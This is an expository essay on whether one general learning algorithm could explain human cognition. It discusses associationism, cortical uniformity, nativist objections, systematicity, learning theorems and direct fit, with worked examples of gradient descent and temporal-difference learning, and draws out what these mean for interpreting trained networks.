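# Could one general learning algorithm explain human cognition, and what would that mean for interpreting trained networks?

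## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

According to the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis, people learn to see, speak, plan and do much else through one general method rather than through separate mechanisms for each ability. Much of its present appeal comes from artificial neural networks, which are computer programs built from simple units with adjustable connections. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights (the strengths of its connections), which hold what it has learned about how objects look. Engineers understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but nobody known to Lillicrap and Kording felt that they grasped how the weights enable the network to distinguish cats from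 dogs, even though anyone with the file can inspect every weight.

From this they conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the connections that result, so neuroscientists should put more of their effort into the rules. They reason that a trained network has absorbed detail from a complicated world, and that detail of this kind can't be reduced to a short summary.

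A learning procedure can be much shorter than what it produces, but that doesn't mean there is only one procedure. A brain with five learning rules, each a page long, would still be easier to describe by its rules than by its synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. The claim that there is one learning algorithm therefore needs further evidence.

The figure of 100 lines counts only high-level code, and leaves out the large software libraries that the code calls. It also leaves out the images, without which the code cannot produce a recogniser. ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition in the 2010s, supplied 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, according to Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's lecture slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*.

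### What goes into a trained network

A learning algorithm, in the broad sense, is any procedure that changes a system in response to experience so that it performs better. For a neural network, it helps to distinguish five things. The architecture is the fixed plan: the units, the layers they form, and how they connect. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that learning sets. The objective is the quantity that learning reduces or increases, such as prediction error or reward; engineers call it a loss function when the aim is to reduce it. The update rule determines how each parameter changes after an experience. The training data are the experiences the network learns from.

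The training recipe consists of the architecture, the objective and the update rule, but not the data. Lillicrap and Kording point out that engineers already write up their work in roughly this way. The papers on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo, a program that beat champions at the board game Go, give the recipe in a few equations and only refer to the data, because nobody could usefully convey a million pictures to a reader.

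### One weight, worked by hand

The most common update rule in artificial networks is gradient descent, which moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the network's prediction is wx, where x is the input and w is a weight. The only training example has input 2 and target 6. The objective is the squared error, (wx − 6)². The weight starts at 0, so the first prediction is 0 and the squared error is 36.

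The gradient is the slope of the error, or how fast the error changes as w grows. For this objective it equals 2x(wx − 6), which is 2 × 2 × (0 − 6) = −24 at the start. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly would lower the error. An increase of 0.01, for instance, would lower it by about 0.24.

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight. The new weight is therefore 0 − 0.05 × (−24) = 1.2. The prediction rises to 2.4 and the error drops to 12.96. At the next step, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2.4 − 6) = −14.4, so the weight goes up by 0.72 to 1.92 and the error drops to about 4.67.

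| Steps taken | Weight | Prediction | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 | −14.4 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 | −8.64 |
| 3 | 2.352 | 4.704 | 1.68 | −5.18 |

Each step closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap between prediction and target, so the weight creeps towards 3 and the steps get smaller as it comes near. The step size matters. At 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would throw the weight to 7.2 and the error up to 70.56, and later steps would make things worse. (The course slides of Hinton and colleagues use half the squared error. That halves every gradient but leaves the destination where it is.)

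If we change the target from 6 to 10 and train again, the weight moves toward 5 instead of 3. The procedure is the same in both runs, so the difference comes entirely from the data. In this sense, parameters store information about the world.

Real networks have the same five components, but much larger ones. One example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) describe in *Direct-fit to nature*.

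| | One-weight network | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One input, one connection | 22 layers that scan an image for local patterns |
| Objective | Squared error | Put images of one person close together, and images of different people apart |
| Update rule | Gradient descent | Gradient descent on samples of the data |
| Training data | One example | 200 million images of 8 million people |
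| Parameters | 1 | 140 million |

In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through everything that comes after it, so its slope is harder to work out. Backpropagation computes, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to the error. Gradient descent then uses those numbers to change the weights. People often conflate the two, but the difference is important when asking whether a brain could do either.

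Unlike with FaceNet, anyone can also read the one-weight network's final weight and say that the output is three times the input. Parameters are opaque when people can inspect all of them but have not worked out from them a description of the network's behaviour short enough for a person to understand.

### Three readings of "one learning algorithm"

Researchers have used the phrase, or phrases close to it, for at least three different claims.

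1. The single-rule reading: the same update rule operates everywhere in the brain.
2. The uniform-cortex reading: the same circuit and the same update rule repeat throughout the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Structures outside the cortex may learn in other ways.
3. The family reading: brains and artificial networks all belong to one family of fitting processes, whose architectures, objectives and update rules may differ.

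The single-rule reading has the longest history, descending from associationism, the view that minds learn from experience by forming and adjusting links between ideas, or between stimuli and responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* lists Locke and Hume among the philosophers who came close to a pure version of this view, and Edward Thorndike, Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner among the psychologists. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) traces the claim of uniformity through the psychologists. In 1911, Thorndike claimed that the same few laws appeared in every set of animal experiments and throughout the history of how people have managed one another. Skinner later extended operant conditioning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, to language, social life and culture.

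Many associationists, however, allowed for two core processes: operant conditioning and classical conditioning, in which Pavlov's dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. Thorndike and Skinner were also describing behaviour and had no way to measure how a synapse changes, so they held the single-rule reading only by extension. A model of classical conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 later connected conditioning to neural networks. In their model, an animal adjusts the strength of each stimulus in proportion to the gap between what happened and what all the stimuli present had led it to expect. Rescorla remarked in 1988, in a passage that Rothschild quotes, that this is virtually the same as the "delta rule" of early neural networks. The one-weight example above uses the delta rule.

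Neuroscientists reached the uniform-cortex reading by a different route. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, found that cells in the cortex form small vertical columns. In a review of the area that handles touch and body sense, he set out a general principle of "the unit module and the distributed system". In his best-known statement, from 1978, he argued that the processing function of cortical modules is qualitatively similar in every region, and that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". He distinguished this claim from Karl Lashley's older idea that one part of the cortex can stand in for another.

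Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, made the idea famous in his book *On Intelligence* (2004), where he credited Mountcastle with discovering "a common algorithm" for all cortical regions. The word "algorithm" is Hawkins's. Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function, as Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* observes. A processing function is what a circuit does with its signals, not how its connections change, so two regions could process signals alike and still learn by different rules. Mountcastle's statement therefore supports the part of the reading about circuits, but the part about learning needs separate support.

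Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, proposed a version explicitly about learning. Slides by Hinton and colleagues describe the cortex as "general purpose stuff" that experience turns into special-purpose hardware. In the spoken lecture, as transcribed in *Neural Networks*, he added that the cortex looks similar all over, which strongly suggests a fairly flexible, universal learning algorithm. The hypothesis also influenced Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, though the evidence is second-hand. According to the forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, Ng said in an interview that Hawkins had publicised the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis and that it had pushed Ng, as a young researcher, towards work that might lead to general AI. The post defines the hypothesis as the idea that one algorithm does most of the brain's cognitive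 work, which leaves some room for exceptions.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has steadily criticized this reading. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), he accepted that the cortex looks fairly uniform at first glance, but objected that researchers who expect it to perform one standard computation had not agreed on what that computation is.

Hasson and colleagues hold the family reading. They write that architectures, learning rules and objectives vary considerably across biological and artificial networks, but that the networks share "direct fit", their name for learning that adjusts very many parameters to dense data without searching for the rules that produced the data. By their count, a human brain has over 100 trillion adjustable synapses that can serve as these parameters.

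One of these readings can be false while the others are true. If experimenters found one learning rule in the cortex and another in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, the single-rule reading would be false, but the uniform-cortex and family readings would be unaffected. The family reading is much less likely to be false than the other two, but only because it claims so little, since almost any learner adjusts something in order to do better at something. Rothschild makes a similar point about theories on which all learning is testing hypotheses or updating probabilities. These accounts are uniform too, but only at a level so abstract that the concrete procedures may differ completely between tasks. For the family reading to have content, its proponents must say what it rules out. Hasson and colleagues deny that the brain generally works by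 finding compact rules and applying them beyond its experience, and this denial could turn out to be wrong.

### The rival view

An opposing tradition holds that the mind has many special-purpose parts, some of them in place before learning begins. Its central terms are "domain-general", for a mechanism that serves every kind of task, and "domain-specific", for one that serves a single kind, such as language or face recognition.

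The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children have a language faculty, an inborn capacity specific to language. He argued that the speech children hear and the correction they get provide too little information for a general learner to work out a grammar. In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the idea to perception. He described fast, automatic modules for vision, language and other kinds of input, which work largely without access to the person's other knowledge. He thought that reasoning and settling beliefs, by contrast, draw on everything a person knows. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke concludes from experiments with infants that babies start with a small number of core knowledge systems, for such things as objects, other agents, number and places, and that later learning builds on these.

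None of them denies that people learn a great deal. Rothschild notes that both Spelke and Susan Carey, another psychologist often labelled a nativist (a believer in inborn knowledge), put learning at the centre of child development. No one on the other side thinks that a mind can start with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* point out that if every mental process had to be learned, nothing would be there to do the first learning. The two sides disagree about how much is there at the start and how specific it is.

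Fodor's second objection concerns the kind of learning, not the starting point. He and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks treat learning as a sort of statistical modelling, whereas some human learning consists of "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence". A child who learns this way is doing something other than adjusting a network's weights, at least at the level where psychologists describe it.

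The brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, held that intelligence comes from this diversity and not from any single principle. The appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* replies that different structures might still arise from common principles, as the paths of comets and planets both follow from gravity. This reply shows that a common principle is possible but gives no reason to think there is one.

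The two sides conflict less than their history suggests, at least over the single-rule reading. An update rule determines how parameters change but not where they start. In the one-weight example, w could have started at 2.9 instead of 0. The first prediction would then have been 5.8, nearly right before any learning, and gradient descent would have applied the same rule. A good starting value and the architecture are both forms of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Evolution could have given infants strong biases about number or agents while a single rule made all the later adjustments. Rothschild accepts this. He thinks the success of artificial networks supports a shared learning mechanism but does not undermine the evidence for domain-specific biases in children.

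The uniform-cortex reading is easier to refute, since a language area with its own inborn circuit would be direct evidence against it. The family reading conflicts with Fodor and Pylyshyn, because learners who frame explicit hypotheses do what direct fit is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The link to interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out those computations from a network's weights and its activations, the values its units take on a given input. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that learning explains a mind better than the learned connections do, the best explanation of an artificial network may be its recipe and its data, and researchers who search the weights for a readable account may find only fragments. If they are wrong, and trained weights do contain structure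 that people can describe, a short recipe is only part of the explanation for networks, and perhaps for brains.

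## How one update rule can learn many different skills

The one-weight network could learn because its training example came with a target, 6. The gap between prediction and target determined the direction and size of each step. Most of what people learn comes without such a target. A chess player finds out only at the end of a game whether the moves were any good, and a painting of a cat has no correct answer. Rothschild argues that much recent progress in AI came from researchers finding ways to construct targets for problems like these, so that gradient descent could work on them. He calls what these methods share supervised learning, meaning learning from pairs of an input and a correct output.

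### Four ways to obtain a target

Image recognition is the simplest case. People label each picture "cat" or "not cat", and the network turns the pixels into a probability that the picture shows a cat. Suppose it outputs 0.3 for a picture of a cat. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, which here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Backpropagation and gradient descent then adjust all the weights slightly. If the output for this picture rises to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.92.

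Language models don't need people to label their training data, because the text supplies the labels. Given "the cat sat on the", the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the label is the next word in the text. If that word was "mat" and its probability was 0.05, the loss is about 3.00. Doubling the probability to 0.10 would reduce the loss to 2.30. A ten-word sentence yields nine such examples. Real systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rothschild considers the mechanism ordinary but finds it startling that this training produces systems that translate, summarise and hold a conversation.

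To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to a real picture and have the network predict the noise. Say a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the noise adds 0.25. The network receives 0.85 and should output 0.25. If it outputs 0.10, the squared error is 0.0225. The engineers know the right answer because they added the noise themselves. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise, remove some of the predicted noise, feed the result back in, and repeat until an image emerges.

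Games are harder, because a win or a loss after 40 moves doesn't show which moves were responsible. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton helped to invent, gets round this by predicting how promising each position is. After every move, it revises the estimate for the position before the move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the current estimate of the value of s. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, V(s) estimates the chance of winning. The reward received between s and s′ is r, the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and α is the step size. The bracket contains the difference between the earlier estimate and the later one, which uses evidence from one more move.

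Suppose V(s) = 0.5, r = 0, γ = 1, V(s′) = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The update raises V(s) to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53. If the next move wins the game, r is 1 and no further position follows, so V(s′) rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82. The next time play passes from s to s′, V(s) rises again, to 0.53 + 0.1 × (0.82 − 0.53) = 0.559. The effect of a win spreads backwards, game by game, to the positions that led to it. A program can then choose moves that lead to high-value positions.

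Chess has too many positions to list, so a network computes V from the board, and gradient descent reduces the bracketed error. Gerald Tesauro built such a network for backgammon in the 1990s, and DeepMind later extended the approach to video games, chess and Go. This case fits supervised learning less closely than the others do, because the target r + γV(s′) includes the network's own estimate and shifts as the weights change, whereas a picture's label stays the same throughout training.

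| Problem | Input | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | A picture | "Cat" or "not cat" | People who label pictures |
| Modelling language | The text so far | The next word | The text |
| Generating images | A picture with added noise | The noise | The engineers who added it |
| Playing games | A position | Reward plus the value of the next position | Later play and the network's own estimates |

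Rothschild concedes that one can attach some kind of score to almost any learning problem, so that alone means little. He is impressed that these particular targets were precise enough to drive learning in practice. Some problems remain unsolved. For example, he notes that general-purpose deep networks without special scaffolding do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them.

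### What this vindicates in associationism

Rothschild asks what we would learn about human learning if AI systems turned out to be useful models of it. He grants that these systems train on far more data than any person encounters, that their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation, and that they fail in ways people don't.

Rothschild argues that associationists were right about two things. They held that one basic way of learning serves many domains, and gradient descent now trains networks for vision, language and games. They also held that learning proceeds by small corrections, without symbolic reasoning to guide it, as gradient descent does. An old objection has also nearly collapsed. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons to think neural networks would never explain structured thinking. Rothschild no longer finds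 this plausible.

The successes in the table are good evidence that a single update rule could be enough to learn a wide range of skills, but much weaker evidence that the brain has only one, since engineers naturally reuse a method that works. The architectures, objectives and data also differ between these successes, so the shared rule accounts for only part of each one.

Rothschild limits his associative account to training, which slowly adjusts a language model's weights. When the finished model works through a problem, its weights stay fixed, and what it does looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Associative learning can therefore produce a system that doesn't think associatively, so human reasoning is not evidence against associative learning in people.

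He also attributes much of the networks' success to their architectures. A convolutional network, the standard design for vision in the 2010s, applies the same weights to every small patch of a picture, and he doubts that networks could feasibly have learned to recognise objects without some such constraint. In the system that turns noise into a picture, the network learns only single steps, and engineers assemble them into a loop after training. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) go further in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, citing experiments in which networks generalised well without any gradient-based training. They conclude that a network's design does more than its update rule to make good solutions easy to reach. If they are right, gradient descent may be one of several procedures that would have worked, and its presence in every row of the table is weaker evidence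 of its importance than it seems.

A shared rule is also compatible with the inborn biases discussed earlier. Rothschild mentions a proposal by Celia Heyes and colleagues that evolution put such biases mainly into perception, attention, motivation and movement, and left the central mechanisms of learning general.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton, whose work supplies Rothschild's most striking example, thinks supervised learning is the wrong model altogether. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that it "is not something that happens in nature". An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes, he argued, but nobody shows it the correct eye movements. Animals observe that one thing follows another and that their actions have consequences, but they get no examples of what they should have done. Schools do provide examples, but Sutton sets schooling aside as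 peculiar to humans and says that squirrels learn all about the world without it.

Patel replied that children copy the sounds and words of the people around them. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting, but he regards such imitation as a small addition to the prediction and trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

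Rothschild replies that animals don't need labels from nature if they can construct their own. Whatever happens next can serve as the label for the prediction an animal just made. Dopamine signals in mammals appear to track an error much like the bracketed term in the temporal-difference rule.

Sutton and Rothschild disagree partly about what "supervised learning" means. Sutton reserves the term for cases where someone supplies the right action, while Rothschild applies it wherever a target corrects an output. Sutton himself lists prediction among the basic learning processes of animals, which is all Rothschild's reply requires, so Sutton's objection fails as an objection to error correction in general.

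This objection has more force against next-word prediction as a model of how children learn to talk. Sutton argues that the training shows a model what it should say, whereas a child says something and finds out how people respond. He adds that a language model in use makes no lasting adjustment when something unexpected happens. Patel counters that models do change their approach partway through a problem, and that developers now add reinforcement learning on top of next-word training. Both replies are fair, but changing approach within one problem doesn't change the model's weights, while a squirrel keeps learning throughout its life.

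### Can such learners be systematic?

The best-known argument that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain thought comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that symbols explain it. A mind that represents the first sentence by combining separate symbols for John, Mary and seeing into a structure can rearrange the same symbols to represent the second. A neural network may represent each sentence as an unanalysed whole, so its design doesn't ensure that a network that can represent one sentence can also represent the other.

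Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that many replies miss the point because they show only that some network behaves systematically. They imagine a language with two names, a and b, and one relation, R, which allows exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four would produce perfect behaviour without explaining why every speaker of the language has all four rather than only three. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection in principle to networks that implement a symbol system, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, but they denied that such networks would add anything to psychology.

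The recent evidence on behaviour is mixed. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small network had met the challenge after training on many miniature languages, in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", "fep blicket" means three red discs. At test time, the network's weights were fixed, and it had to interpret new combinations of words from a new language after seeing a few examples.

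Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic, using 100 randomly generated phrases, each under every pairing of words with colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25. It had trained on rules whose outputs were two to eight discs long, and it could learn to repeat a disc any number of times within that range, but not nine times or even once. When they retrained it without any outputs of length four, it could not reliably produce outputs of that length. They didn't give people the same tests, but it would be strange if someone who understood "three times" and "five times" could not manage "four times".

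Woydt and colleagues add that the original test was easier than it seemed. In 179 of the 200 validation episodes, the combination of rules had already appeared in training under different labels, so the network could have succeeded partly from memory. On its worst episode, the network answered only 41 per cent of queries correctly.

Small vision networks have similar trouble. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on combinations of properties absent from training. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations helped. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual reasoning tasks, enlarging the networks from 1 million to 25 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards, brought no significant gain.

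Large language models do much better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these models combine ideas well enough to undermine the old case for symbols in the mind. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings or odd capitals can change a model's behaviour, but they judge the gap between networks and people to be smaller than ever. They also observe that people are less systematic than the symbolic ideal. However, GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, though that model dates from 2023.

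Networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, contrary to the argument's prediction, but it is still true that learning by error correction does not ensure systematic behaviour. The successes seem to depend heavily on the variety and scale of the training, which are matters of data and architecture. The networks that fail use much the same update rule.

The demand for an explanation remains. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations. The best evidence about representations comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), in which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested an idea that their co-author Paul Smolensky had developed decades earlier in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by just adding up a list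 of numbers for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Smolensky proposed binding each word to its role, such as subject or object, by multiplying the word's numbers with the role's numbers, and then adding the results.

McCoy and colleagues found that such sums closely approximate the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced the representations of the input in one model, GPT-OSS, with values computed from the formula, its accuracy on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit a single part of a representation. After they moved "clever" from the object of a sentence to the subject inside the network, its answers matched the altered sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the intended change appeared about 90 per cent of the time. A formula fitted to examples in which "scientist"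 was never the subject still worked on sentences where it was.

If this holds up, a model that represents one sentence has the parts needed to represent the other, which is the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. But the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and they do not claim to know how the network builds these representations. Nor has anyone shown that training on text must produce them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that the network implements a symbol system. Even so, gradient descent would have built that system without anyone designing symbols into it, so a general learning rule could still explain where the symbols came from.

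### Two theorems and what they leave open

People who argue about general learners often cite two mathematical results that show less than they seem to. One seems to show that a neural network can learn anything, and the other that no learner is better than any other.

In 1989, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a general form of the universal approximation theorem, which concerns what networks can represent. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any error tolerance greater than zero, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that tolerance of the function at every point in the region.

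For example, a network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 using units placed at the boundaries between 100 equal slices of the interval. Each unit switches sharply from 0 to 1 at its boundary, and its outgoing weight equals the rise in the curve from the middle of the slice before it to the middle of the slice after it. The weighted sum of the units is a staircase that follows the curve and is never off by more than 0.01, and using more slices reduces the error.

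Building this staircase requires knowing the curve already, but a learner has only examples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable weights from them. Many networks can also fit the same examples but give different outputs everywhere else, and the theorem doesn't specify which one training will produce. The construction also becomes too large when there are many inputs, since ten inputs, each cut into 100 slices, require 10²⁰ blocks. Polynomials can approximate any such function too, so this property can't be what makes neural networks special.

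In Rothschild's example, networks that approximate Newton's laws exist, but ordinary training doesn't arrive at them. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that training usually finds patchwork solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are hopeful that a theory of the training process is emerging, but the field does not yet have a complete one.

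David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners are equally accurate on inputs they have not seen, when accuracy is averaged over all possible targets. This result is called the no free lunch theorem. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible targets. A learner sees that the first three inputs are labelled 1 and must predict the fourth label. Only two targets fit, 1111 and 1110. A learner that continues the pattern and one that bets against it are each right about one of these targets, so both average 50 per cent. The same is true whatever the first three labels are, so the two learners also tie over all 16 targets.

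Researchers have often taken this to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner, which would count against a general learning algorithm. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem's average gives equal weight to every target, and almost all targets are noise. They measure structure with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The labels in real datasets can be shortened by far more than 20 bits, so they are very different from the targets that dominate the theorem's average.

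They then show that networks have a matching bias towards simple patterns. They arranged entries from data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, like pixels in an image and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised well, even though they were designed for data with spatial structure, which these tables lacked. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer expressions to generate. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

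This answers the no free lunch objection to general learners, but it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is the only bias a learner needs. The vision networks generalised on tabular data, but that doesn't make them the best method for it, and a child may need more specific biases to learn a language from the speech they hear. How simple a solution is also depends on the machine that runs it. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they can't run many short programs that would generalise well. For example, one line of code can repeat a step until some condition holds, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single pass when the number of repetitions has no limit.

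## Generalising from dense data without learning the rule

Hasson and colleagues think a network usually succeeds without finding the simple rule behind its data, which one might not expect if training favours simple solutions. In direct fit, a network handles each new case according to how close it is to the examples the network was fitted to, and it need never represent the rule that produced them.

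The account depends on the distinction between interpolation, predicting a case that falls among the examples, and extrapolation, predicting one beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can estimate the temperature at one o'clock by averaging, without knowing what heats the air. To estimate the temperature in six months, they need to know about the seasons.

If noisy measurements come from a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², a model of this form has only three parameters to set, and once they are right it can predict points far beyond the data. A model with hundreds of parameters may pass through every noisy point and swing wildly in between, which Hasson and colleagues call "explosive overfit". They argue that statistics textbooks, which warn against models with too many parameters, overlook that a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can also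 match the data and still behave smoothly between the points. Such a model predicts about as well as the parabola within the range of the data, though not outside it.

### Three simulations

Hasson and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units each, and one output, for a total of about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on 10,000 new values between −15 and 15. The predictions lay on the curve inside the training range but were badly wrong outside it. A sine function with a single adjustable number would have predicted correctly across the whole test range.

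The second simulation used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next. It received 100 values of a wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but none at exactly 3 or 4. The network could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

In the third case, Hasson and colleagues imagined a world in which the sine rule holds only between −5 and 5. Outside that range, they used a random walk to generate a curve with no simple formula. They retrained the first network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. A scientist who had discovered the sine rule from the earlier data would be wrong over two-thirds of the range.

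From this they infer that data covering a wide enough range can turn extrapolation into interpolation. A learner with data from many winters and summers can predict the temperature six months ahead without understanding the seasons.

The network's failure to continue the sine wave partly reflects its architecture, so the failure shows less than it seems to. Infinitely many curves match the sine wave between −5 and 5, and nothing in an ordinary network favours the ones that keep repeating. A network built from units that compute sines might well have continued the wave.

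The successes depend on having only one input. Both curve-fitting simulations had about 1,000 training points for every unit of x, which is easy to arrange along a single line. With many inputs, the number of examples needed grows very quickly, as the number of blocks did in the staircase construction. No brain or company could sample the world that densely, so direct fit can work only if real data occupy a tiny and orderly part of the space of possible inputs.

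Hasson and colleagues also warn against concluding that the first network had learned the sine function within the range it was trained on. They argue that anything like a sine wave found among its units would be a by-product of the data, not a rule the network uses. Their argument can't hold for every network, since one small network trained on clock arithmetic learned an exact procedure.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

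Networks with this many parameters can also fit data that contain no pattern at all. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels with random ones, so that one frog might count as a truck and the next as a ship. They then trained standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones. These are the results without any added safeguards against overfitting:

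| Network | Weights | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

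The networks memorised the random labels perfectly, whereas guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. This took only modestly more training time and no change to the training settings. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception matched 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

This was hard to reconcile with the standard theory of learning, which explains good generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. A close match to real labels is good evidence that a model has found a pattern if that type of model is too inflexible to match random labels, but not if it can match anything. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, each made of 3,072 numbers, that comes to 103,072 weights, and Inception had 16 times as many.

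Only the labels differed between the two runs, so Hasson and colleagues conclude that the explanation lies in the world and not in the features of the model. They list five conditions under which heavily parameterised models generalise:

1. The world has a stable structure.
2. The examples sample it densely and widely.
3. The model has a high-dimensional space in which to encode what it meets.
4. The objective picks out distinctions that matter for behaviour.
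5. Regularisation, meaning any pressure towards smoother or sparser solutions, prevents explosive overfit.

But the table shows that the world can't be the whole explanation. When trained on true labels, Inception and the fully connected network had the same images and a similar number of weights, and both fitted the training data perfectly. Inception then classified 86 per cent of new images correctly, compared with only 52 per cent for the fully connected network. The difference came from architecture, which isn't a separate item on the list, although Hasson and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that different architectures suit different tasks.

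The fifth condition also needs care. Engineers usually regularise a network explicitly, for example by penalising large weights or training on cropped copies of the images. Using both raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

Some of the regularisation may come from gradient descent itself. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁ + 2w₂ and the target is 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly. If both weights start at 0, every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, so training ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective doesn't penalise large weights. Zhang and colleagues show that linear models in general behave this way, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why some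 architectures generalise better than others.

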